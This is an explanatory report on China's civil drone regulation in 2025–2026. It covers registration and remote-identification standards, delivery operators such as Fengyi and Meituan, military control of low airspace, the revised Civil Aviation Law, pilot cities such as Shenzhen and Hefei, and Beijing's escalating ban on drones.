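China already had drone registration rules in 2017. Liang Feng, who heads a low-altitude technology institute at a vocational college in Shandong, says in *管住无人机“任性飞”！两项新国标明年5月1日起实施* (李 and 岳, 2025) that under those rules owners couldn't change their records and officials did little to follow them up. He adds that the rules weren't binding, whereas companies and users must obey a mandatory national standard. The main practical difference is that the check no longer depends on the owner's honesty. In 2025 an owner could fly a drone without registering it, but a new drone in 2026 can't take off until it is registered.

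The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will enforce another mandatory standard from 1 January 2027, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The standard requires a unique product code on each drone and its packaging, which should help investigators trace a drone whose owner is unknown.

### What police and controllers can see

The other standard of May 2026 covers identification in flight. From the moment it is switched on, a drone must send its identity, position, speed and status at least once a second, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025). It must simultaneously broadcast this information over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to anyone nearby and report it through a network to the CAAC's platform.

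The broadcast is unencrypted, so an ordinary phone can pick it up. China's July 2026 paper for ICAO describes fixed receivers small enough to install all over a city, with a range of more than three kilometres in good conditions. Because the message includes the controller's location, police can go to the pilot without waiting for the drone to land. Anyone else with a phone can find the pilot too, which reduces pilots' privacy and may make those doing unpopular work less safe.

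The network report gives a wider view. The CAAC announced in March 2026 that its management platform would receive and process the reports, according to LexisNexis' *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification Transmission* (2026). The drone must send them directly to the platform, and the user must have no way to switch them off, according to GMT8 Press' *CAAC* (2026). This is stricter than the standard, which also allows reports from the remote control or a company's cloud system. Under the stricter rule, a user can't hide a drone simply by closing an app or disconnecting a controller from the internet. The Interim Regulations require the air traffic authorities, the CAAC, the police and the industry ministry to share data through a national platform that includes the CAAC's.

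A report from a drone identifies the registered owner, who may not be the person flying it. The standard covers the drone's position, speed and identity, but not what it is carrying. Controllers don't yet rely on these signals to keep aircraft apart, and the ICAO paper describes their use in air traffic control as a subject for further research.

More than 150 Chinese manufacturers complied with the identification standard by July 2026, but owners of older drones have until May 2029 to comply in full. Manufacturers had to provide upgrades within 12 months of the standard's publication on 31 October 2025. In the meantime, owners can meet part of the requirements with an add-on module weighing less than 35 grams, which is little extra weight for a delivery drone but a lot for one under 250 grams. Drones from before 2024 that can't report to the platform at all may fly only if the air traffic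 authorities approve an application.

### Modified and home-built drones

An owner who changes the height, speed or tracking functions of a light or small drone must record the new details on the national platform, and the modified drone must follow the rules of whatever class it now belongs to. For example, if an owner removes the speed limiter from a light drone and it can then fly faster than 100 kilometres an hour, it becomes a small drone, and the owner needs a licence and insurance. If the owner disables tracking, the drone no longer qualifies as small either. It becomes a medium drone and needs airworthiness approval, which a hobbyist is unlikely to get.

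In practice, both standards of May 2026 rely on the manufacturer, whose software prevents an unregistered drone from starting and whose hardware sends the signal. A drone built from parts and run on freely available flight software has no manufacturer to build in these controls. Home-built drones of up to 25 kilograms need no airworthiness approval, although they must still meet the mandatory standards. If the builder ignores the standards, nothing stops the drone from taking off. It does not appear on the platform or on anyone's phone, and the police can find it only with radar, other sensors or a witness.

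The registration standard explicitly exempts simple flying toys and model aircraft. A model aircraft can weigh up to 25 kilograms, provided that it cannot hold its height or position automatically and a person steers it throughout. This can include racing drones that the pilot flies through an onboard camera. Model aircraft may normally fly only in airspace set aside for them, but they need not identify themselves to anyone outside it. A drone sold as a toy or model must still meet the registration standard if it performs like an ordinary drone.

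The standards therefore work best against people who buy a standard drone and fly it carelessly, who are probably the great majority of owners. Identifying their drones also makes unidentified aircraft easier to notice. But the system offers little protection against someone who deliberately avoids detection, so security services cannot assume that no drones are flying just because none appear on their screens.

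### How delivery networks grew

Operator certificates did not hold back the industry's growth. Nearly 20,000 organisations held one by the end of 2024, according to 环球网. Under CCAR-92, a certificate lasts 24 months. If all of them stay in business, the CAAC and its regional offices must renew about 10,000 certificates a year, or 40 every working day. Many of these certificates belong to small firms with simple operations, but certification specialists are in short supply, so officials can't spend much time on each one.

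Fengyi Technology, the drone arm of the courier SF Express, was the first company in China to receive the certificate, ahead of the two passenger operators certified in March 2025, according to Fengyi's head of government affairs, Chen Xiaohui, in 经济参考报. Fengyi carries parcels, refrigerated medical supplies, farm produce and construction materials, and flies to islands and other offshore sites. It made 290,000 flights in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Daxue Consulting's *China’s low-altitude economy*. That is roughly 800 flights a day. Fengyi has opened 1,400 routes in all, so each would have averaged about one flight every two days if all the routes were still in use. At its main base in Shenzhen, nearly 200 aircraft serve 400 routes.

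Meituan has concentrated its flights on far fewer routes. It began working on drones in 2017, and by November 2025 it had 65 routes in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou and had completed more than 740,000 orders. A year later it had made over 1.4 million delivery flights, according to Xinhua. If each order took about one flight, Meituan made nearly half of all its deliveries in those 12 months, at about 1,800 a day. That would average 28 flights a day on each of the 65 routes, although the company has probably added routes since.

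The contrast suits the two businesses. A courier can justify a rarely used route if each flight carries many parcels to a village or an island, but a meal service needs constant orders between the same few points. The contrast also affects risk. Meituan's drones cross the same streets many times a day, so the company can study those streets in detail, but the people who live there are exposed to far more flights than people under a typical Fengyi route.

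Night deliveries began in Shenzhen in September 2025. Daxue Consulting reports that night orders doubled soon afterwards, but does not give the starting figure. It also reports that Meituan's newest drone can fly in moderate rain and snow, in winds up to force six and at temperatures from -20°C to 50°C. Drones of up to 25 kilograms have no type certificate data sheet, where the CAAC would confirm such limits. Any binding limits would be in the operating specifications attached to the company's certificate.

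In December 2025 Meituan introduced what it calls a "low-altitude aviation network", with a new dispatch system and an automated relay station, to replace separately managed routes. If Meituan opened the network to other companies' drones, it couldn't act as their traffic service provider while still delivering meals with its own drones, because CCAR-92 bars providers of traffic services from operating drones. It could lease landing sites or sell delivery capacity without breaking that rule.

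CCAR-92 sets no general limit on how many drones one person can supervise. Certified-category flights must have at least the crew required by the flight manual, and the CAAC can set conditions for specific-category flights in the operating specifications. The rule does require that a pilot be able to override an automated drone at any time. One person watching ten drones can meet that requirement when only one is in trouble, but a sudden storm or network failure could affect all ten at once. Assessing each drone's risk separately would not account for this.

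Daxue Consulting's figures cover routes, flights and orders, but not failures or the number of drones per supervisor, which would be more useful for judging safety. The CAAC similarly requires commercial operators to send it data on their routes, flight numbers, hours and cargo, and to file an annual report on their business, shareholders and staff, but the listed items do not include accident or failure rates. The CAAC could therefore know much more precisely how fast a delivery company is growing than how often its drones malfunction.

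Chen says the revised Civil Aviation Law has settled the problems of airspace access and legal uncertainty, and that the remaining obstacles are demand, infrastructure, operating costs and common standards. He works for a company that benefits from the law, but the list is plausible.

### Drone standards at ISO

China is also trying to shape the rules that other countries use. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Drives Global Drone Standards to Anchor Expanding Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), it jointly led work on an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for how drones detect and avoid obstacles. The standard covers detection distances, safe separation and what a drone should do in an emergency while landing, and is meant for crowded cities with tall buildings and radio interference. ISO standards are voluntary unless a government adopts them, but a common test for obstacle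 avoidance would help regulators anywhere compare products. Chinese delivery companies have more experience than most of flying in these conditions.

ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards have also accepted a Chinese proposal for testing the security hardware that protects a drone's digital identity. Good hardware of this kind would make that identity harder to fake, which an unencrypted broadcast alone does not do.

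The United States and Europe already require drones to broadcast their identity, but the Chinese standard uses a different message format and adds the compulsory network report. The ICAO paper attributes the difference to the volume and variety of low-altitude traffic in China and to its extensive mobile networks. There are also technical reasons for the format, which fits the whole message into a single transmission and leaves room for new data later. However, a manufacturer selling in all three markets must support more than one system, and a receiver built for one format may not be able to read a drone that uses another.

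Companies also help write the domestic standards. Daxue Consulting names Meituan and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE among them and concludes that this gives established firms an advantage. A requirement that suits an established firm's fleet can be expensive for a newcomer to meet.

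## Who controls the airspace, and how much of it has been opened?

The CAAC registers drones, licenses pilots and certifies operators, but other authorities, many of them military, decide who may enter the air above a city and when. A delivery company can therefore have all of these CAAC approvals and still have nowhere to fly. Factories can produce drones much faster than those authorities open new airspace.

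### Who gives permission

Under the Interim Regulations, "air traffic management bodies" manage drone flights, each in its own area. These bodies are units within the military and the civil aviation authorities, according to *简评《无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例》*, a commentary by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (王, 孟 and colleagues, 2023). The air force organises flight control nationwide, so the unit that answers an application is often military. In November 2026, police, transport officials and civil aviation inspectors in Ningxia, a north-western region, published a notice on where to report illegal drone flights. The notice put "troops" in brackets after "air traffic management bodies" (央广网, *宁夏三部门联合划定无人机飞行边界*, 2026).

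The military has practical reasons to be careful. Its own aircraft train close to the ground, and controllers can't steer them around drones they can't see. Controllers also have an incentive to refuse delivery routes, because they bear none of the company's losses but would face serious blame if an approved drone hit a helicopter.

Controllers have traditionally approved flights or routes one at a time, with applications due by noon the day before. One hobbyist told 江西日报's *监管新规落地，无人机该怎么飞？* (2026) that approvals were slow, and showed the reporter some refusals with reasons attached. A representative of an aerial photography club in the same province said that its paperwork had grown noticeably but nearly all its applications had succeeded. Both accounts are probably accurate. Applying a day ahead is a nuisance for a photography trip, but a delivery company needs long-term approval for fixed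 routes. CTILS's *China's Civil Aviation Law Revisions for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) cites research that found approval for low-risk flights in cities complex and slow.

The open airspace is also poorly matched to demand. In Guangdong, the province with the highest output target, 40% of the airspace is suitable for low-altitude flights, but its overlap with the areas of concentrated demand is only 25%, according to research that CTILS cites. Customers live in cities, which also have the airports, railways and military sites that controllers protect. A delivery route needs an unbroken line of open airspace, so one closed strip along a railway can make the open areas on both sides much less useful. *空域开放赋能低空经济高质量发展的挑战与应对* (贺 and 公, 2025) traces part of the problem to divided and overlapping powers over airspace, and concludes that the real opening has been limited.

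### Suitable airspace

The widest opening so far is for small drones. "Suitable airspace" for micro, light and small drones lies outside controlled airspace and below 120 metres above the ground. Yang Honglei, deputy head of Anhui's transport department, explained in 凤凰网安徽's *低空放飞有规矩！安徽明确无人机适飞空域* (2026) that people flying these drones for fun don't have to file a flight plan there. Airports and their surroundings, military zones, railways and high-voltage power lines are excluded at any height. 太原晚报's *无人机飞行进入“硬约束时代”* (2026) also lists prohibited zones, major public infrastructure and areas where military aircraft fly very low.

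The national drone platform's map shows suitable airspace in blue and controlled airspace in white. In July 2026 a Ministry of Public Security official told pilots to check the map before every flight, and Yang warned them to watch for temporary closures.

Authorities redrew the map in May 2026. The changes in Hunan, which took effect on 14 May, appear in 湖南卫视's *新版适飞空域范围发布* (2026).

| Area | Suitable airspace before | Suitable airspace after |
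|---|---|---|
| Hunan province | 43% | 75.5% |
| Changsha, Zhuzhou and Xiangtan together | 24.8% | 63.1% |
| Urban Changsha | under 0.5% | 82.9% |

Hunan's increase was the largest in the country, but the province still ranked only seventh for the share of its area that is open. Before May, hobbyists in Changsha, the provincial capital, had almost nowhere to fly without an application. The map changed that month, while the city's buildings and the drones stayed the same.

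The new map came two weeks after the identification standard took effect. That timing fits what a CAAC air traffic official told 江西日报, that the authorities can open only the airspace they can control, and can control only what they can see. But at least two-thirds of the drones registered at the end of June had probably been on the register since 2025, and their owners have until 2029 to fully comply. Hunan therefore opened its airspace before the authorities could reliably see most of the fleet.

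The opened layer also reaches only 120 metres, while the low-altitude economy usually extends to 1,000 metres, so opening 75.5% of Hunan's area frees about 9% of the volume of its low airspace. Drones over 25 kilograms, passenger eVTOLs and helicopters do not benefit, and most delivery drones must still apply for approval. The opening mainly benefits people who use small drones to take photographs, survey land or inspect buildings.

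Crewed aircraft can benefit from simpler paperwork. A wildlife park in Changde, Hunan, averaged more than 200 helicopter take-offs a day over the May holiday, and it makes all its pre-flight applications through one phone program. Since 1 May, by contrast, Beijing has banned people from bringing drones or their core components into the city.

### What the revised law changes

China took almost a decade to revise its Civil Aviation Law. The State Council consulted the public on a draft in August 2016, but the legislature's standing committee did not hold its first reading until February 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Civil Aviation Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The committee adopted the revised law, which has 262 articles, on 27 December 2025.

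Article 74, the main provision on airspace, now requires those who divide up the airspace to consider the development of the low-altitude economy alongside civil aviation, national defence and the public interest. They must also ensure that the use of airspace is "rational, safe, adequate, and effective". Legislators added "safe" in the last week before the vote, according to the standing committee's gazette (2026). The article does not rank these interests or reserve any airspace for the low-altitude economy, so a military unit can consider a delivery company's needs and still refuse its request.

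Another late addition, which legislators made at the request of government departments, may matter more. Under it, the national air traffic management body manages the country's airspace and makes the rules on airspace and flights. The CAAC is a separate authority in the same law. The revision gives the low-altitude economy a legal claim to consideration, but it also confirms that the CAAC, which is responsible for promoting that economy in civil aviation, doesn't control the airspace.

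Legislators added the chapter on promoting development to the first draft in June 2025, after calls from companies, local governments and members of the public. Its Article 225 commits the state to better allocation of low-altitude airspace, platforms for supervising low flights, and certification and flight rules suited to the sector. In the final days, legislators added a second paragraph to the article, asking ministries and provincial governments to write development plans "as needed". Article 221 calls for more training of certification staff and for certification graded by risk. None of these provisions has a deadline or a budget.

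The provisions on drones are more concrete. Under Article 34, anyone who designs, makes, imports, maintains or flies a civil drone needs airworthiness approval unless the rules exempt them, and makers must give each drone a unique product code. This writes the existing system, including its exemptions for small drones, into national law. Article 61 requires civil airports to have equipment for detecting and countering drones. The definition of civil aircraft excludes aircraft on military, customs, police and firefighting missions, so it does not cover a police drone on patrol, even in airspace it shares with delivery drones.

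The draft that the transport minister presented in February 2025 also provided for a system to collect, analyse and publish civil aviation safety information. If the CAAC uses it to publish drone failures, outsiders could compare the growth in flights with the rate of faults. The data that delivery companies must now report do not allow that comparison.

### The 300-metre line and the move to filing

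经济参考报 reported in October 2026 that the law sets out graded management of airspace below 300 metres and replaces part of the old case-by-case approval with filing, under which an operator notifies the authorities and may fly unless they object. Either change would open the airspace meaningfully. But neither is in Article 74 or in the articles on the low-altitude economy, which Sở Văn hóa và Thể thao Hà Nội (Hanoi's culture and sports department) translates in full into Vietnamese in *Quy định liên quan đến kinh tế tầm thấp* (2026). The legislature does not mention them in its own account of its changes either.

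The 300-metre line most likely comes from the *National Airspace Basic Classification Method*, which the CAAC issued in December 2023. It divides airspace into seven classes. Controllers direct traffic in classes A to E, while G and W are uncontrolled. Class G is mainly airspace below 300 metres outside the zones around airports, and class W is part of the airspace below 120 metres, for small drones.

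This classification differs from the one in the drone regulations, which treat all airspace above 120 metres as controlled. The air 200 metres above a field can therefore be uncontrolled for a light aeroplane but controlled for a camera drone.

A separate set of airspace regulations, which would bind both military and civil controllers, went out for public comment at the end of 2023. They had still not become law in February 2026, according to CTILS.

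### After the first hundred days

There is little evidence of change since 1 July. Zhu Keli, the research institute head, told 经济参考报 that local project applications and airspace trials were moving faster, but gave no figures. In August the city of Guiyang launched a flight-service platform and gathered its airspace data in one place. The article also reports that companies have made progress toward certification, but they began that process long before the law took effect.

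The application process did not change for most applicants on 1 July. The Interim Regulations remained in force, so pilots outside the cities testing new ways of managing low-altitude airspace still applied to the same authorities, with the same deadline.

Experts consulted by 经济参考报 called for rules on graded airspace, market entry and classes of airworthiness approval, and for provinces to coordinate their airspace. Their call for graded airspace rules suggests that the law had not already set up graded management below 300 metres. In August the credit-rating agency Dagong made a similar list in 羊's *新《民用航空法》施行* (2026), adding standards for building the supervision platforms.

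Filing is also still partly a proposal. In *面向低空产业链的试飞能力建设和空域治理思考*, 潘, 王 and 张 (2026) argue that the number of aircraft is outgrowing the capacity to control them. They propose that controllers direct large, fast aircraft precisely and let small, slow ones file their flights, with operators held responsible afterwards for anything that goes wrong. This would save controllers time where mistakes do the least harm, but it depends on finding the operator, which is hardest with home-built drones and other aircraft that don't identify themselves.

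### The supervision platforms

The authorities hope that better information will let them approve more flights. According to Kong, the Central Air Traffic Management Commission's November 2025 requirements for linked national, provincial and city platforms cover functions such as flight filing, alerts and coordinated responses to problems, and standardise the interfaces so that the platforms can exchange data.

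The data come from registrations, flight plans and the signals that new drones transmit. Some provinces are also building their own sensors. Zhejiang, for example, has a provincial centre, local stations and 33 monitoring points.

The authorities share these data with one another, but the public sees much less. Zhejiang's phone service, which opened in June 2026, lets users enter a place, route or area to check the weather and whether it is suitable airspace, according to 浙江在线's *“浙里畅飞”来了！* (2026). Pilots must apply separately on the national platform for permission to enter controlled airspace.

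The older systems overlap. In Taiyuan, the capital of Shanxi, police tell owners to register twice, once on the CAAC's platform and once in a police app. Companies drafting *低空空管系统设计要求* (2026), a technical standard for low-altitude traffic systems, describe data barriers between levels of government in their notes. The notes on *低空空域感知地面系统设计要求* (2026), a companion standard for sensors, report blind spots below 3,000 metres for small aircraft without ADS-B, the signal airliners use to broadcast their position. These companies sell such systems and benefit from describing a gap, but China's delegation to ICAO admitted the same weakness in surveillance.

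Under the Interim Regulations, the air traffic authorities, the CAAC and the police can each order a flight to stop, seize equipment or use technical countermeasures such as jamming. A city transport department can run a platform and see a drone heading towards a stadium, but it must call one of them to stop it. If the drone isn't transmitting, someone has to locate it first.

*Toward Low-Altitude Airspace Management and UAV Operations* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which most drones follow pre-planned missions over isolated radio links and the authorities cannot reliably identify or trace intruders. It proposes using mobile phone masts as radar, so that the network can detect drones that transmit nothing. In field tests, several masts working together detected drones with a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) as small as 0.1 square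 metres. A small camera drone has a cross-section roughly a tenth that size, so the tests do not show that the network would detect the most common kind of intruder.

Luo and colleagues also want the platform to send commands directly to drones. Controllers could then redirect a delivery drone within seconds, without waiting for its operator. But anyone who broke into the platform could redirect thousands of drones, so its security would matter as much as the drones' own.

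It is also unclear who should run the local platforms. 羊 recommends that companies set up by local governments to finance infrastructure run flight-service platforms, coordinate flight plans and fly patrols for public agencies. One such company in Pinghu, a city in Zhejiang, has completed 4,128 patrol flights. If running a city platform counts as a drone traffic service, CCAR-92 doesn't allow the same company to also fly patrols. The platform rules that could settle this are among those still missing.

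### Why aircraft disagree about height

A platform that receives every aircraft's position can still miscalculate how far apart they are. Latitude and longitude follow a common global standard, but aircraft and maps measure height from different starting points. *The Vertical Challenge of Low-Altitude Economy* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main systems for measuring height.

| Height measured from | Who uses it | Main weakness |
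|---|---|---|
| Air pressure, set to a local reference | helicopters and other crewed aircraft | changes with the weather |
| Average sea level | maps and surveyors | each country has its own reference |
| The ground directly below | drone rules, including the 120-metre limit | needs an accurate, current terrain map |
| The ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's shape | satellite navigation in drones and eVTOLs | doesn't show height above ground or sea |

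Suppose a helicopter crew keeps to 300 metres above sea level using an altimeter that converts air pressure into height. Near the ground, pressure drops by about one hectopascal for every eight metres of climb. If the weather has lowered the pressure by five hectopascals since the crew set the altimeter, it reads 40 metres too high, and the helicopter is actually at 260 metres. A drone flying at its legal limit of 120 metres above the ground, over a hillside 130 metres above sea level, is at 250 metres, which is 10 metres below the helicopter.

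The drone's satellite receiver gives a different number. Height above the ellipsoid, *h*, equals height above sea level, *H*, plus a local offset, *N*:

*h* = *H* + *N*

The offset varies from place to place by up to about 100 metres either way. If it is −30 metres at this hillside, the drone reports 220 metres. A platform that compares the two reported heights, 300 and 220, shows a gap of 80 metres when the real gap is 10. Each aircraft is where it should be according to its instruments, and no alarm sounds.

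Converting between satellite height and sea level is easy because surveyors have mapped the offset. Correcting the pressure error is harder because the platform needs the current pressure near the helicopter and the setting its crew is using. Heights above ground depend on terrain maps, which some governments restrict for security reasons and which new construction can make out of date within months. Some of these maps show bare ground and others include buildings. A drone whose software uses the second kind could fly over a 100-metre tower at 220 metres above the street and still record a height of 120 metres.

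Yan and colleagues, most of whom work at a low-altitude research institute in Shenzhen, point to near misses between drones and helicopters in that city. They propose that all aircraft in low airspace report their height above the ellipsoid, with standard formulas to convert it for older instruments and maps. They applied the method to the management of separate blocks of airspace in Shenzhen, and then estimated its effect on safety with a collision-risk model. If controllers assign two aircraft to levels *S* metres apart, and their height errors are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the real gap is:

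*S* + *e*₁ − *e*₂

The planner looks for the smallest separation *S* that keeps the chance of a collision below a safety target. Smaller errors allow a smaller *S*, which fits more layers of traffic into the same airspace. The researchers found that using satellite heights reduces the required separation. Their error figures come from the flight logs of drones running PX4, an open-source flight control program, so the result is most reliable for separating drones from other drones.

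Mixing drones with crewed aircraft is harder. ICARUS, a European research project on the same problem, gave priority to pressure-based heights because crewed light aircraft already use them. Owners of those aircraft would otherwise have to pay to replace or supplement their instruments, mainly to make room for drones.

A common satellite standard would also expose every aircraft to the same failure. Tall buildings can block or reflect satellite signals, and jamming could make height readings unreliable for every aircraft in a district at once. A pressure altimeter doesn't use those signals and would keep working, so there is good reason for passenger aircraft to carry one alongside a satellite receiver.

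## What do the pilot cities try out, and who answers for safety there?

The new map of May 2026 did not help passenger eVTOLs or heavy cargo drones. Their best chance of regular flights is a local trial, in which the central authorities let one place use procedures that don't yet apply elsewhere. The CAAC has set up test zones for drones, some provinces have reformed how they manage low airspace, and the Central Air Traffic Management Commission chose six cities, at least provisionally, for eVTOL flights.

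### The CAAC's drone test zones

The test zones came first. Under the CAAC's guidelines of May 2020, *民用无人驾驶航空试验基地（试验区）建设工作指引*, a city government applies for a zone, the CAAC's regional office reviews the plan, and a panel of experts assesses it. The guidelines describe five settings: crowded cities, islands, cargo routes over thinly populated land, high plateaus, and general uses such as rescue and inspection away from crowds. The organisation running the tests must judge the risk acceptable before each round of flights and store its flight data in a dedicated cloud system. The zone reports to the CAAC through the regional office every December and must eventually produce standards that other places can copy.

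To host a trial zone, local governments have to show that they already have a drone industry, funding and supportive policies. This is a practical way to find willing hosts, but it means the cities with the most to gain from drones run the trials. The CAAC evaluates the zones "at an appropriate time", with no fixed schedule. It must announce new zones, but the guidelines don't require anyone to publish the yearly reports.

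The first 13 zones were in Beijing, Shanghai, Hezhou, Hangzhou, Zigong, Anyang, Nanjing, Tianjin, Yulin, Shenyang, Dongying, Anqing and Ganzhou, according to AIN's *China's Aviation Regulator Establishes Unmanned Aviation Zones* (2020). EHang, which was already flying trials in Hezhou, Yulin and Tianjin, announced the list. Hangzhou planned to use drones for freight, emergency medical supplies and security at the Asian Games, as *Hangzhou selected as pilot zone for unmanned aviation* (2020) reported. The CAAC later added more zones, including one in Chongqing's Liangjiang New Area that, according to a city government notice, was approved in August 2022 after a preliminary review, an oral defence and a site visit. Its tests include carrying freight through mountain valleys, maintaining large cargo drones and controlling distant drones by satellite internet.

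### Provinces that reform their airspace

Test zones give companies somewhere to fly, but the CAAC can't open the surrounding airspace by itself. The provincial reforms address this by having the military, civil aviation officials and local governments plan low airspace together in advance. Hunan was the first province to extend its trial to its whole territory, and Kong credits it with leading the reform.

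Anhui was also in the first group of provinces to do this. Small drones can fly without an application over 57% of its area, or about 79,900 square kilometres, according to 大皖新闻 (2026), an Anhui news outlet. The province has also designated 84 blocks of "annual" airspace and approved 70 "annual" routes, which are running totals rather than figures for a single year. "Annual" seems to mean that an operator can use a block or route for a year without applying for the airspace each time.

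Anhui's 70 annual routes are few for a province of 140,000 square kilometres. Meituan alone had almost as many in four cities in late 2025, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of route. Hefei, the provincial capital, has built more than 180 landing sites. Small drones can use some of them without a special route, but larger aircraft need one, and the city can build landing sites faster than controllers can find safe paths.

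### The six eVTOL cities

On 18 November 2024, Sun Weiguo of the China Air Transport Association, an industry body, told a forum in Kunshan that the Central Air Traffic Management Commission would soon begin eVTOL trials in six cities. They were Hefei, Hangzhou, Shenzhen, Suzhou, Chengdu and Chongqing, according to JiangsuNow's *全国六个!苏州成为eVTOL试点城市之一* (2024). The list was preliminary, and China Daily (2024) attributed the names to unnamed insiders. Of the six, only Hangzhou had been among the first 13 drone test zones.

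The trials cover airspace up to 600 metres. Food delivery and city inspection flights usually stay below 120 metres, freight drones fly between 120 and 300 metres, and sightseeing and passenger flights often go above 300. A city with real authority over this airspace could therefore manage nearly all the expected traffic.

The cities' powers are much less clear. According to JiangsuNow's Chinese text, the trial documents authorise "some" local governments to manage this airspace, while its English text describes greater autonomy in planning routes and airspace. Shenzhen Daily's *City to pilot eVTOL program* (2024) reported only that local governments would be involved in managing it. An official with delegated authority might approve a flight alone, while one who is only involved needs a controller to agree. Sixth Tone noted that week that the authorities had not released the detailed documents.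 The more limited role seems more likely, because the revised Civil Aviation Law, adopted a year later, confirmed that the national air traffic body manages the country's airspace.

Cities did not have to be on the pilot list to host passenger trials. The EH216-S flies in Hefei and also in Guangzhou, which is not one of the six. An operator certificate from the CAAC and permission to use specific airspace evidently matter more than pilot-city status.

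### Shenzhen: law, platform and insurance

Shenzhen, home of the drone maker DJI, has gone furthest in writing its own rules. Its regulations on promoting the low-altitude industry took effect on 1 February 2024 and were the first local law of their kind in China. They cover infrastructure, flight services, industrial support and safety, so the same law obliges the city to support the industry and help police it. Kong puts Shenzhen in a "market-driven" group with Guangzhou and Zhuhai, where companies try new uses quickly, and describes Beijing and Shanghai as led by regulation and research.

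Shenzhen aimed to open 75% of its airspace below 120 metres to small drones by the end of 2025. The International Digital Economy Academy, a research institute in the city, has developed SILAS, a management system that combines airspace, weather and traffic data to help the city schedule flights. A city with hundreds of routes needs such a system regardless of who has final authority over the airspace.

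Insurance is a more unusual experiment. In June 2026 two branches of the insurer PICC provided the first policy for flying an ultralight eVTOL between mainland China and Hong Kong, according to China Daily's *First cross-boundary eVTOL insurance launched to boost low-altitude economy* (2026). The policy covers a Shenzhen company for more than HK$20 million (US$2.55 million) in damage to the aircraft and harm to other people. Hong Kong requires compliant insurance for every flight, and ordinary aviation policies didn't fit ultralight eVTOLs, so mainland companies couldn't fly them there. PICC's Shenzhen branch assessed and accepted the risk, and its Hong Kong company issued the policy.

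An insurer has a direct financial reason to estimate risk correctly, which a city trying to attract manufacturers may not have. But until a new aircraft has a record of failures, an insurer can't estimate its risk much better than anyone else. The published sum also doesn't separate cover for the aircraft from cover for its victims.

Shenzhen plans drone deliveries across its boundary with Hong Kong, with three routes due to open in 2026. One links Shekou with Tuen Mun, another links Wenjindu with Sheung Shui, and the third runs inside a shared technology zone. Hendrick Sin, a Hong Kong deputy to the national legislature, notes that each flight needs approval from both sides, and he wants approved companies carrying low-risk goods to register their flights instead. That would save time, but double approval has the benefit of involving Hong Kong's regulator, which has no part in Guangdong's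 output target.

### Hefei: one window and several roles

Hefei has concentrated on simplifying applications. Its joint low-altitude flight service centre, which 大皖新闻 describes as the first at city level in China, brings together the military, civil aviation officials and the city government. Operators apply at a single window for airspace, routes and flight plans instead of going to each authority separately. The outlet says the centre has shortened the process but gives no figures for waiting times or refusals. The air traffic authorities still decide on applications, and a military controller can refuse one as easily as before.

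The city is also building its own airspace monitoring system, which combines radar, an upgraded mobile network that can detect objects, radio monitoring and optical tracking. This should help it find drones that don't transmit their identity. The city plans more than 30 landing sites for eVTOLs over the next three years.

Hefei's interest in the industry goes well beyond regulation. A city investment company and EHang founded Heyi Aviation, which operates the EH216-S in Hefei, as a joint venture in 2024. The city counts more than 400 companies in the sector, with revenue of over 30 billion yuan in 2025. It also pays for results:

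| What a company does | What Hefei pays |
|---|---|
| Obtains type, production and operator certificates for a passenger eVTOL and operates it in the city | 15 million yuan, once per model |
| Carries sightseers on an approved eVTOL route | 100 yuan per person per flight |
| Carries passengers across the city on an approved eVTOL route | 200 yuan per person per flight |
| Makes more than 500 delivery flights a year with drones of up to 25 kg | 30 yuan per flight |

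The passenger payments can't exceed 6 million yuan a year or half of the company's operating costs for the previous year. At the sightseeing rate, 6 million yuan would cover 60,000 passengers. Heyi Aviation had not begun selling tickets to the public by August 2026, so the payments are more an incentive for future traffic than a reward for existing flights. The delivery subsidy has a more immediate effect, since 30 yuan is probably more than most customers pay to have a meal delivered.

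A company can claim these payments only for certificates that the CAAC has issued or for routes that civil aviation officials have approved, so Hefei can't pay for flights that the CAAC considers unsafe. But the payments also add to the pressure on inspectors, because each approval is worth a known sum to the applicant.

### Beijing: from test zone to ban

Beijing, one of the first 13 test zones, has gone in the opposite direction. It tightened its rules three times in 15 months.

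| In force from | Flying | Owning, selling and transporting |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | only with approval from the air traffic authorities, anywhere in the city | no new ban |
| 1 May 2026 | approval for every outdoor flight | ban on sales, rentals and bringing drones in; owners register with the police |
| 15 November 2026 | ban | ban on owning, storing, selling, renting out or bringing in drones and their core components |

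The first step was the Beijing Municipal Government's notice *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025). Rules effective May 1, 2026 then made Beijing the first Chinese city to ban drone sales and rentals, according to Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026). The rules still allow trials in dedicated flight zones for research, education and industrial testing, Wang (2026) reports in *Beijing approves new drone regulations*.

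Beijing's current rules are far stricter. *多人违规携无人机进京被查处，北京警方发布重要提示*, from the state broadcaster CCTV (2026), lists bans on flying drones, possessing or storing them, bringing them into the city, and selling or renting them to anyone there. Under Article 3, police confiscate any drone brought in and can also fine an individual 500 to 5,000 yuan and an organisation 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. The ban applies even to people who are only passing through by car, train or coach, and to parcels. In the first two weeks, police at checkpoints caught three drivers who knew about the ban, and on 21 November they caught two people who had hidden several drones in a vehicle.

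Owners had two months to take their drones out of the city, post them out free of charge, sell them back or scrap them. The city added 30% to the buyback price, up to 3,000 yuan, for police-registered drones handed in by the end of October, and half that in early November, according to 金融界's *北京市11月起禁个人持有无人机* (2026). Police can approve exceptions. Units with a "special safeguard" role must set up their own safety systems and follow separate rules for any flights, according to 中央社's *北京市再收緊無人機管制 11/15起全域禁飛禁存禁運* (2026).

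Xiong Jinghua, of the Beijing legislature's legal affairs committee, defended the May rules by arguing that the capital faces greater low-altitude safety challenges than other places, according to Unmanned Airspace. On 26 June, between the second and third steps, a light aircraft hit the city's tallest building. The timing suggests that the crash hardened the city's attitude, but doesn't prove it.

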